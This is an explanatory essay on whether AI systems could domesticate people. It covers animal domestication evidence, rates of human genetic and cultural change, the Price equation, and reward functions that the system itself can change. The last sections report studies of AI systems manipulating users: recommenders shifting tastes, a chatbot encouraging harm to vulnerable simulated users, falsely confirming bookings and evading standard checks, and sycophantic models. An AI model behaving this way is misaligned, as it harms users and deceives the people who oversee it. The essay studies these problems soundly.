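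The foxes' skulls also count against Belyaev's explanation. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 30 skulls from the tame line, 23 from unselected farm foxes and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada. The two farmed groups differed only slightly in shape, and both differed from the wild foxes by more than twice as much. Relative to skull size, the wild foxes had braincases about 7 per cent larger in volume and snouts about 2 per cent longer. So most of the change seems to have come with farming, not with the later selection for tameness. Some of it may not be genetic, because diet and confinement can affect how an individual skull grows. Kistner and colleagues conclude that skull shape is not a reliable sign of increased docility. This is a problem for Wrangham's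 account of human self-domestication, which relies partly on the shape of the face.

Several biologists defended the syndrome. According to Gleeson and Wilson, Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that finding the syndrome's traits in the founding foxes cannot show that the syndrome does not exist. This is right, because the foxes' ancestors could have acquired the traits on the Canadian farms. But the reply does not show that Belyaev's selection for tameness produced the traits. Wright and colleagues objected in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that the three criteria exclude traits that nearly all domesticated animals share. They defended a small core of such traits but agreed that there is little evidence that pleiotropy causes them.

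They propose a core of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the brain comparisons used the wrong wild animal. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic ones, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. If this criticism holds, Shilton and colleagues' figure for reduced brains is less secure than it looks. Lord and colleagues accept only increased tameness as common to all domesticated animals, and add that this is true by definition. Under their 2025 definition, even tameness is not common to all of them, because the definition includes bed bugs, which are not considered tame.

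Gleeson and Wilson accept that a variable syndrome exists but explain it by shared pressures instead of shared genes. In their view, domestication disrupts reproduction in four ways:

- Males no longer have to fight one another for mates.
- Females have fewer males to choose from.
- Food becomes more reliable and predators rarer.
- Captivity, or simply living near people, puts mothers under stress, so females that cope with it leave more young.

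Different species would then change in similar ways without any hidden genetic link between coats and temperament. The explanation also accounts for the differences between species, since horns should shrink only where males used them to compete. The best evidence from the foxes is that domestication traits also appeared in the line that the Siberian institute bred for aggression. Selection for tameness cannot have caused them there, although ancestry from the same farms might have. King and Donaldson's rats developed piebald and albino coats without selection for tameness, but they are weaker evidence because inbreeding among so few founders could have exposed rare colour variants already present. Gleeson and Wilson concede that four pressures are harder to test than one.

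New cases may not settle the matter. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared city and country raccoons in photographs from the public and found shorter snouts in the cities. Shorter snouts fit the syndrome, but selection for tameness, a change in diet or Gleeson and Wilson's explanation would account for them equally well. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "syndrome". *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* notes that many scholars use it loosely, for parallel changes of any origin, and few of the critics would object to that use.

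Selection for docility does have side effects, but they depend on the species, its genetic correlations and everything else that changed in its niche at the same time. The evidence doesn't support the fixed set of side effects that Belyaev proposed, so anyone worried about a pressure towards docility in people can't use one to predict what else would change.

### Scoring the hen or scoring the cage

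The direction of selection also depends on what the breeder measures, even when the goal stays the same. An egg farmer who wants many eggs from a whole house of hens might breed from the hens that lay the most. But hens in a shared cage affect one another, and one hen may lay well partly by driving the others from the feeder, which makes them lay fewer eggs.

Geneticists handle this by adding up two effects of a hen's genes, the effect on her own output and the effect on each of her cagemates:

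total effect = effect on herself + (number in cage − 1) × effect on each cagemate

Suppose that an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 extra eggs a year because of her aggression, but the other eight each lay 5 fewer as a result. The cage gains 20 eggs and loses 40, for a net loss of 20. Breeders will keep her daughters if they score individual hens, but not if they score whole cages. The individual score is a proxy for what the farmer wants, much as clicks are a proxy for what a feed's users value.

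In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected hens by family. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, Muir housed each family of birds with the same father together in one cage, then kept or rejected the family as a unit. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* puts the cage size at nine birds. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival complete by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Much of that rise came from hens living longer, as average survival increased from 169 days to 348, but the rate of laying also improved.

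Muir compared the selected hens with an unselected line housed one to a cage, in which 9.1 per cent of hens died in a year. So by the sixth generation, living with cagemates no longer seemed to make the selected hens more likely to die. This comparison does not show what selecting individual hens would have done in the crowded cages.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers fed Japanese quail once a day, with limited room at the feeder, and bred two lines for weight at six weeks. They selected the first line only for the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and the second also for their effect on its cagemates' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained about half a gram per round. The first had gained nothing and more of its birds were dying, because each gain in a bird's own growth came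 with more harm to the others.

Selecting animals by their group's score works best when the group members are related. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, found that weight increased about ten times as fast under selection in quail housed with relatives as in quail housed in random groups, and that fewer of the quail housed with relatives died. A gene for bullying lowers its own family's score when sisters share a cage, because it mostly harms birds that also carry it, whereas in a random cage much of the harm falls on other families.

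Muir concluded that group selection had improved the hens' well-being. Such a large fall in deaths is good evidence for this, but the breeding also changed the hens to suit the cage and left the cage as it was. Mink are a similar case. Breeders have used selection to reduce repetitive pacing in caged mink, but an animal that has stopped pacing may still be frustrated. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* recommends changing the housing that causes the pacing instead.

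### Behaviour that stayed

Hens on bare wire go through the motions of dust-bathing without any dust. Wild junglefowl dust-bathe too, and thousands of years of domestication have not removed the drive. Domestic hens still want to perch, and domestic pigs still build nests before giving birth. In a study of farmed Arctic foxes in large, semi-natural enclosures, both parents cared for the young much as wild Arctic foxes do.

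These animals changed mostly in their thresholds for behaviour, meaning how strong a stimulus must be before they respond. Their repertoire, the set of behaviours they are able and motivated to perform, remained largely intact. Domestic pigs and chickens are less watchful than their wild relatives, explore less and tolerate strangers more readily. They can still be alarmed, but it takes a stronger stimulus. The European Food Safety Authority cites an experiment by Agnvall and colleagues that separates threshold from repertoire. Red junglefowl bred for low fear of humans became calmer, more sociable and less inclined to explore, but their motivation to perch and dust-bathe did not change.

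It is uncertain why these drives survived, but one plausible reason is that breeders did not select against them. A hen that tries to dust-bathe on wire lays about as many eggs as one that does not, so selecting for egg production would have done little to remove the drive.

A drive that survives domestication can help animals live without people again. Pigs, chickens and horses that escape and establish wild populations return to something close to their ancestors' way of life, and the braincases of feral mink have grown back towards wild size. These cases overstate how easy the return is, because animals that escape and die leave no feral population to study. Newly escaped farm mink can hunt to some extent, but they die at a higher rate than mink born in the wild. Even an intact repertoire of behaviours doesn't guarantee independence. House cats hunt, but according to Lord and colleagues,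 their populations fail almost everywhere away from people.

In captivity, the same drives can cause suffering. The European Food Safety Authority defines a behavioural need as a behaviour that an animal cannot be prevented from performing without harm to its welfare. It concludes that domestication leaves such needs largely unchanged, so an animal can be well adapted to a farm in its growth, fertility and temperament and still lack the chance to do something it is motivated to do.

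If pressure on people also mainly changed their thresholds for starting a behaviour, a test of ability could miss the effect. Someone might still be able to read a long book or start a conversation with a stranger, but need a much stronger prompt to begin.

### Where persistence fails

The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from the behaviour of farmed birds and mammals, and the pattern has exceptions even among them. Wolves breed once a year in a short season, whereas female dogs come into heat about every eight months on average and male dogs are ready to mate all year.

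Crops are a more serious exception. Cereals that no longer shatter, and maize, which keeps its kernels on the cob, have lost the ability to scatter their seed. They needed it to survive in the wild, and no stronger stimulus will bring it back. Harvesting selected directly against shattering, because seed that fell before the harvest was not gathered and so was not sown the next year.

So a trait is most at risk when it lowers the score, and dust-bathing may have lasted because it didn't. But a trait that doesn't lower the score can still be lost over enough generations. The milk bacteria lost the genes for using other carbohydrates once they no longer needed them, and bacteria can go through more generations in a year than hens have in all the time people have kept them.

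## Three routes of change in people: genes, culture and individual learning

Premise 3 of the argument is that people retain what AI systems favour or pass it on. It covers genes, shared habits and individual learning, which change at very different speeds, so a pressure too brief to affect anyone's genes could still transform a habit.

### Genes

AI systems can cause genetic selection in people only by affecting who survives to have children and how many children they have. A feed that makes its users angrier causes no genetic selection unless anger, or a trait genetically correlated with it, affects family size.

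Human generations are also long. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, used changes in the pattern of mutations to estimate an average generation of 26.9 years, with 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers. At that average, the 30 to 35 generations that the Siberian foxes went through in 40 years would take people between 800 and 950 years.

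Ancient DNA gives a direct measure of how fast selection has changed people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. At 479 places in the genome, one variant had become more or less common more steadily than migration and drift could explain. The median strength of selection on these variants was 0.86 per cent. In their model, a variant favoured that strongly takes about 5,500 years to rise from 10 to 20 per cent in frequency. One of the fastest, a variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years.

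Most traits depend on many genes, so geneticists predict them with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants. Several scores moved by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, including the score for body fat, which fell. That is roughly 0.003 standard deviations per generation, similar to the change in cereal grains and far slower than the change in the foxes. The scores are based on people in industrial societies, so it is unclear which traits selection acted on in the past.

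Selection has continued in modern populations. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people. Several scores shifted by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. This change is much faster than the ancient average, but emigration or an unrepresentative sample could account for some of it. People whose scores predicted higher earnings and more education tended to have fewer children. This pattern appeared mainly among poorer people and reversed among women who became mothers later.

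Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this by two opposite effects of a higher wage. It makes children easier to afford, but parents also lose more pay for each hour they spend on childcare. If AI changed wages or working hours enough to shift the balance between these effects, it could change the direction of genetic selection.

The biologist Rob Brooks considered other possible effects in a 2024 review, which he summarizes in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. If AI does more of our remembering, human brains might evolve to be smaller, which would make births safer. Apps that imitate friends or lovers might lead people to evolve to feel less lonely without human company, or to be warier of anyone they meet through a screen. If social media deprives its users of sleep and company, natural selection might even favour people who can resist it, which is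 the opposite of what the domestication argument predicts.

The evidence for the effect on brains is thin. Brooks writes that shared knowledge has already shrunk human brains over recent millennia, but Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic variants that predict brain volume in people today. *Pan-Evo*, a review of how information evolves, adds that variants for small brains are rare and usually recessive, so selection might need thousands of generations to make them common (two thousand human generations are about 54,000 years).

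SciTechDaily reports that Brooks expects AI's effect on human genes to be small compared with its effects on individual lives and culture. Records from Estonia suggest that he is right. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) found that women who had their first child earlier had more children in total. Among women with higher education, the strength of selection towards early births was about 0.14. Yet their average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for women born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. If a fifth of the variation in age at first birth were heritable and the standard deviation were five years, selection would have brought first births forward by about seven weeks in a generation, whereas other influences delayed them by three years in less than half that time.

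### People and devices as one evolutionary unit

More radically, selection could come to act on people and their AI systems together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this to the origin of complex cells, when two free-living cells merged and their descendants came to reproduce as one. In Rainey's scenario, a law requires everyone to have an AI device, and when a child is born, the contents of a parent's device are copied onto the child's. These person-device pairs would then differ from one another, leave different numbers of children and resemble their parent pairs, which is enough for natural selection to act on them. Rainey expects selection to make person and device increasingly dependent on each other, until the law is no longer necessary.

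He supports this with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium, one red and one green, which look yellow when mixed equally. Every 48 hours, the researchers threw out the 30 least yellow of 60 communities and started two new ones from each survivor. Yellow communities were still there after 35 rounds. When they picked survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every community.

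So selection from outside can keep two partners together. Support for the idea that the partners then evolve to need each other comes from mathematical models. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but people would need more than 900 years. If one company supplies the same updated model to all its users, unrelated families will have nearly identical devices, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Rainey also fears that a state or religious group could put algorithms on the devices that steer people towards its own goals. That could happen within a single generation, without any evolutionary transition.

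### What would change the genetic estimate

Embryo selection could make genetic change much faster. Suppose each couple had five embryos and chose the one with the highest polygenic score for some trait. Their children's scores would average about 0.8 standard deviations above those of embryos picked at random. If the score accounted for a tenth of the trait's variation, the trait itself would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if only one birth in a hundred involved this choice, the population's average score would rise by 0.008 standard deviations per generation, more than twice the ancient rate. This assumes that the parents all wanted the same thing, which would be more likely if they relied on the same adviser. Editing genes that children inherit could have even larger effects. *Human enhancement* raises the possibility that large-scale genetic engineering would exponentially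 increase people's influence on their own evolution.

Culture can also create selection on genes, given enough time. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* gives the example of herding animals for milk, which favoured people who could digest milk as adults. According to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, that selection has kept the same direction since the Neolithic, whereas selection on some other traits has reversed. A pressure from AI systems would need to persist about as long as dairying has, which is thousands of years, and so far developers have replaced these systems every few months.

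### Machine culture

Culture can change much faster than genes, because people can copy one another at any age. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. It argues that AI alters variation, transmission and selection, the three processes by which culture evolves.

AI adds variation when it produces something people had not thought of. Professional Go players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, as judged by a program stronger than any human. They improved suddenly after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves, but also began to play moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier players.

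Chatbots affect cultural transmission because people now learn from them much as they would from a teacher or a book. They may help to preserve knowledge, and some projects use them to revive dying languages. But language models perform poorly in languages with little training text, so a writer who uses one to polish a text in such a language may lose some of the text's distinctive features.

Recommendation systems affect selection by choosing what people see and suggesting whom to follow. On X, formerly Twitter, these suggestions disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already most popular. Companies often design recommendation systems to maximize engagement, which can favour emotionally or morally charged posts. Creators also adjust their content to what they expect the systems to promote.

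People also select among machines, by choosing products and rating answers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which recommendations shape users' later interests, and what those users then do becomes training data for later systems. People changed by earlier selection therefore help steer later selection.

### The Price equation

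If a habit declines, people may be copying it less, or those who have it may be giving it up. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two. In words:

change in the average = effect of people copying some variants more than others + average change within those who carry the variants

In symbols:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a person's value for the trait. For a habit, z is 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. The number of people who learn from that person is w, and its average across the population is w̄. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if people with a high z attract more learners and negative if they attract fewer. In the last term, Δz is the average z of a person's learners minus that person's own z, and E is the average over everyone. Because Δz is multiplied by w, people with many learners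 count for more in that average.

The covariance term is selection, and the last term is transmission. *Price's equation made clear* explains that selection covers all change that comes from shifts in frequency, while transmission covers the rest. In genetics, the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are not directed toward useful results. The breeder's equation relies on this term being close to zero. In culture, transmission can be the larger of the two terms.

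In a hypothetical population, 60 per cent of people read news articles to the end and 40 per cent read only headlines. In each round, people copy headline reading 10 per cent more often, relative to how common it is. So w is 1 for full readers and 1.1 for headline readers, and the mean, w̄, is 1.04. The covariance between w and full reading is −0.024, and dividing it by w̄ gives a change of −0.023. Full reading therefore falls from 60 to 57.7 per cent in the first round.

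Odds make the later rounds easier to follow. The odds that a person reads articles to the end start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and each round divides them by 1.1. After 12 rounds the odds are 0.48, so about 32 per cent of people still read to the end.

If 2 per cent of full readers also give up the habit of their own accord after each round of copying, the transmission term in the first round is −0.012, and full reading falls to 56.5 per cent instead. The table compares this with other cases.

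| Copying | Individual switching per round | Full readers after 12 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines favoured by 10% | None | 32% | Almost none |
| Headlines favoured by 10% | 2% of full readers give up | 24% | Almost none |
| Headlines favoured by 10% | 2% of headline readers return to full reading | 44% | 22% |
| No difference | 5% of full readers give up | 32% | Almost none |

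The first and last cases look the same after 12 rounds, although the last involves no selection. Changing what a feed promotes might help in the first case but would do much less in the last, where people stop for their own reasons. In the third case, a small flow of people back to full reading is enough to sustain the habit indefinitely, even though selection continues throughout.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes a similar point with three simulations of singers. Each ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each learner had five teachers. Songs became simpler at about the same rate in all three. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs became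 simpler anyway.

So a trend in what people do is not enough to show that AI systems selected for it. The equation also describes a past change but does not predict the next one. It requires knowing who learned from whom, which is reasonable for the sounds of a first language but harder for political opinions. Nettle points out that two people who argue for years influence each other repeatedly, so neither can simply be treated as the other's teacher.

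### Whether optimization strips out variety

Selection can use up the variation it needs, as it did in maize. If everyone read only headlines, the covariance would be zero however strongly a feed favoured headline reading. *The sterile society* (Yong, Groome and Tan, 2026) argues that modern technology is bringing many parts of life closer to this state. When goals such as good research are hard to measure, people and organizations compete on proxies such as the number of papers. Technology makes it easier to find what raises the proxy, and competitors have to adopt it or fall behind. Yong and colleagues call this hyperselection, and they think it removes the variety a society needs to cope with new conditions.

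They regard AI systems as the most advanced "hyperselection engines" so far, because the results of one round of optimization become the input for the next. For example, a system learns what to show from posts that attracted many clicks, and people then make more posts like them.

The mechanism is plausible, but Yong and colleagues present no new measurements of variety. Several of their examples are critics' complaints, such as that Arsenal made football duller by relying on set pieces to win the 2025–26 Premier League. Go is a counterexample, because human play became more varied after AlphaGo, which optimized a single score, winning. One likely reason is that AlphaGo explored moves that people had neglected, whereas a feed that learns only from past clicks is less likely to try anything new. Winning is also the actual goal of Go, while clicks are only a proxy. Optimization seems most likely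 to reduce variety when the score is a poor proxy, few strategies raise the score, and trying anything else puts people at a large disadvantage.

### Learning without inheritance

Habits and preferences can become common even if nobody passes them on, for example when an optimizing system teaches the same thing separately to each new user. The Price equation can describe this case if we treat each person a year later as their own "descendant". Everyone then has exactly one descendant, so w, the number of descendants, is the same for all and the covariance is zero. Any change in the average comes from the last term, which measures the average change within individuals.

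Suppose that each year 10 per cent of the people who lack some preference acquire it from a feed, while 7 per cent of those who have it either lose it or die and are replaced by newcomers who lack it. Nobody learns it from another person. The share of people with the preference will still settle at about 59 per cent and stay there for as long as the feed keeps running, even after everyone from the first generation has died.

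If domestication requires heritable change, this is closer to taming. But if the exposure never stops, an observer who looked only at adults could not tell the two apart. Removing the feed would reveal the difference. In the example, the share of people with the preference would halve in about ten years, whereas removing the pressure behind a genetic change would have no such effect.

### Speed, reversibility and control

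| Route | Length of one round | What reversal requires | Who controls the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | About 27 years | Surviving variants and many generations | Mostly nobody; with embryo selection, parents and those who design the score |
| Culture | Hours to years | People or records from which others can relearn | Companies that rank content, along with users and creators |
| Individual learning | A single exposure, or many | Less exposure, if the preference fades without it | The company that runs the system, and users who can limit their exposure |

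Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for culture and learning than for genes. Twelve monthly rounds of copying take a year, while twelve human generations take more than three centuries. Genetic change can reverse, but slowly. Akbari and colleagues found that one variant, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 per cent over 6,000 years, then fell to about 3 per cent over the next 3,000.

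Learned changes are easier to undo in principle, but cultural change can make an individual's preferences harder to reverse by removing what that person would go back to. Someone who has stopped reading long articles can start again tomorrow if publications still print them. But if so few people read long articles that no publisher can make money from them, that person may have none to read.

Control over the pressure is also more concentrated than it was during the domestication of crops. Early farmers each chose the seed for their own fields, and none could have changed selection on barley as a whole. A company that runs a large feed can introduce or remove a harmful pressure on all its users with one update to what the feed rewards.

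## When a system scores better by changing its users

A company that chooses what its feed rewards may put pressure on its users' tastes without deciding to. Three conditions are enough to create this pressure: the system's score depends on what users do later, such as whether they click tomorrow; what it shows them today affects what they do later; and training keeps any behaviour that raises the score. The system can then earn more clicks by finding content that better matches users' tastes or by shifting those tastes towards content that easily gets clicks, and a click adds the same amount to the score either way.

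Nobody has to program the second method, and the system does not need a concept of preference. An engineer who trained it by trial and error would see only that some sequences of recommendations led to more clicks than others.

### A ten-period example

Suppose a feed can follow one of two policies for ten periods. The matching policy shows content that suits the user's present taste and earns 0.5 clicks per period, or 5 in total. The altering policy shows content that the user likes less at first, so it earns only 0.3 clicks in the first period. But the exposure changes the user's taste, and the same kind of content then earns 0.8 clicks in each of the other nine periods, for a total of 7.5.

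A short-sighted system, which counts only the current period's clicks, picks the matching policy, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A far-sighted system, which counts all ten periods, picks the altering policy. Counting two periods would be enough for it to make that choice, since the altering policy gets 1.1 clicks over two periods and the matching policy gets 1.0.

Whether 7.5 is better than 5 depends on whether the user's earlier or later preferences count. By the user's original taste, the altering content would score 0.3 in every period, or 3 in total, against 5 for the matching content. By the altered taste, the altering content would score 0.8 in every period, or 8 in total. If the matching content scores only 0.2 per period by that taste, its total is 2, and the ranking of the two policies is reversed.

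### When the reward function itself changes

Researchers often describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add one element, θ, which stands for the user's cognitive state. It covers anything that affects how the user judges events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The total reward over H periods is then

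Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

where s is the state and a is the action. An ordinary decision process has only one θ. Here, somebody has to decide which θ should judge each period, and the mathematics does not supply the answer. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that the user could reach. The ten-period example is ambiguous in this sense.

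Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 now, but once he believes the theories he will rate each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's view at the time, exposing him scores better overall by the third period. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple cases in which the user can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average score than any policy that leaves the user alone, a system that looks far enough ahead always does best by changing the user. In the ten-period example, those averages are 0.8 with the changed user and 0.5 with the user left alone.

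They compare eight rules for choosing which θ to use for evaluation. The table shows how each rule applies to the ten-period example, assuming that without the system the user would still see the matching content and keep the same taste.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Policy chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Altering | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
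| Final | The user's at the end, for all periods | Altering | Ignores every earlier judgement |
| Initial | The user's at the start, for all periods | Matching | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Matching | Gives up on any improvement over that course |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the system may not change how it develops | Matching | Often permits only inaction |
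| Myopic | The user's now, for the current period only | Matching | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One that the designer declares correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody must decide which is correct |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every one the user could reach must find the system no worse than its absence | Matching | Often permits only inaction |

The altering content could be conspiracy theories, where the case for blocking seems strong, or foreign films, which the user finds difficult at first and then comes to love. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the real-time and final rules allow both, and five of the other rules block both. A privileged standard can distinguish them, but only because somebody has already decided which taste is better. Any account of which preference changes are legitimate therefore has to come from outside the formalism.

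Rules that look protective can also fail by permitting influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even after his preferences had changed and he was miserable.

Existing systems already follow some of these rules implicitly. Recommender systems trained for long-run engagement come closest to the real-time rule, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, is closer to the final rule, because people compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have persuaded or flattered the reader.

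### From hidden incentives to user tampering

Researchers described the problem in recommender systems before they had a general theory of changing rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender's inputs are its users, so it can make its predictions more accurate by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to do this hidden if the system does not act on it, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

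In their simulation, each of several recommenders learned only to predict what its current users would click, which gave it no reason to plan ahead. At intervals, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring recommenders with copies of the highest-scoring ones. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so a recommender could score well partly because it had already changed its users. This selection therefore favoured recommenders that made tastes more predictable, although none of them had learned to plan ahead.

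*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a simulated media recommender that does look ahead. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action, and learned to make recommendations that changed users' preferences. In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which tastes changed. The results therefore show that ordinary learning methods will exploit changeable tastes, but finding out how changeable real people's tastes are requires measuring them.

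### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot can learn directly from its users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on approval from users simulated by other language models. The model was already safety-trained and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

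In one version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

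Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about failed bookings, but it began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

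In most of these cases, the chatbot exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had rather than changing what they wanted. The closest case to preference shaping is a task in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the short term and then rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

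Meta has run similar training with real users, but for a milder signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so that is roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

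The model also learned to say goodbye too early, because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had not wanted shorter conversations. The test did not measure whether users' preferences changed.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 unintentionally made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*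 reports that some testers had found the model slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a comparison test had responded well.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how much training on approval increases agreement with a user's false beliefs. (Sycophancy is the usual term for such agreement.) In words:

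change in the share of answers that agree = cov(agreement, weight) ÷ average weight

An answer's weight is e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization. The selection term of the Price equation, applied to answers instead of people, gives the change in how often a model agrees with a false belief. It is the covariance between agreement and weight, divided by the average weight. Suppose the model agrees in 30 per cent of its answers, and those answers carry 1.5 times the weight of answers that correct the user. The covariance is 0.105 and the average weight is 1.15, so agreement rises by 9 percentage points. If the model had agreed in only 1 per cent of its answers, agreement would have risen by half a point, because selection has little effect where there is little variation, as in breeding.

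From this, Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy the model had before this training, which may be most of it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference training raised the level in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later rise came in a stage that rewarded verifiable answers, when one model's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 per cent.

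These findings weaken the common claim that approval training is the main source of sycophancy. But the models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, so the study does not show what happens when a company trains on live ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did. The findings also fit the formula, which predicts that approval training will amplify agreement only where agreeing answers earn more reward. Agreeing answers often do earn more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

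### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to make a system optimize only for immediate reward. This works in the ten-period example, because a short-horizon system never accepts 0.3 clicks now in order to get 0.8 later. But some influence raises the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click today and makes users trust the feed less tomorrow. A short-horizon system always chooses clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The false booking confirmations also arose in conversations only two turns long.

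After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward making people easier to satisfy, as the altering policy does. The experiments with simulated approval do not show which effect would be larger. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training became so unstable that this is weak evidence.

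Short horizons also rule out useful influence. A tutoring system scored only on the current exchange has no incentive to begin a difficult explanation that will help the student five exchanges later.

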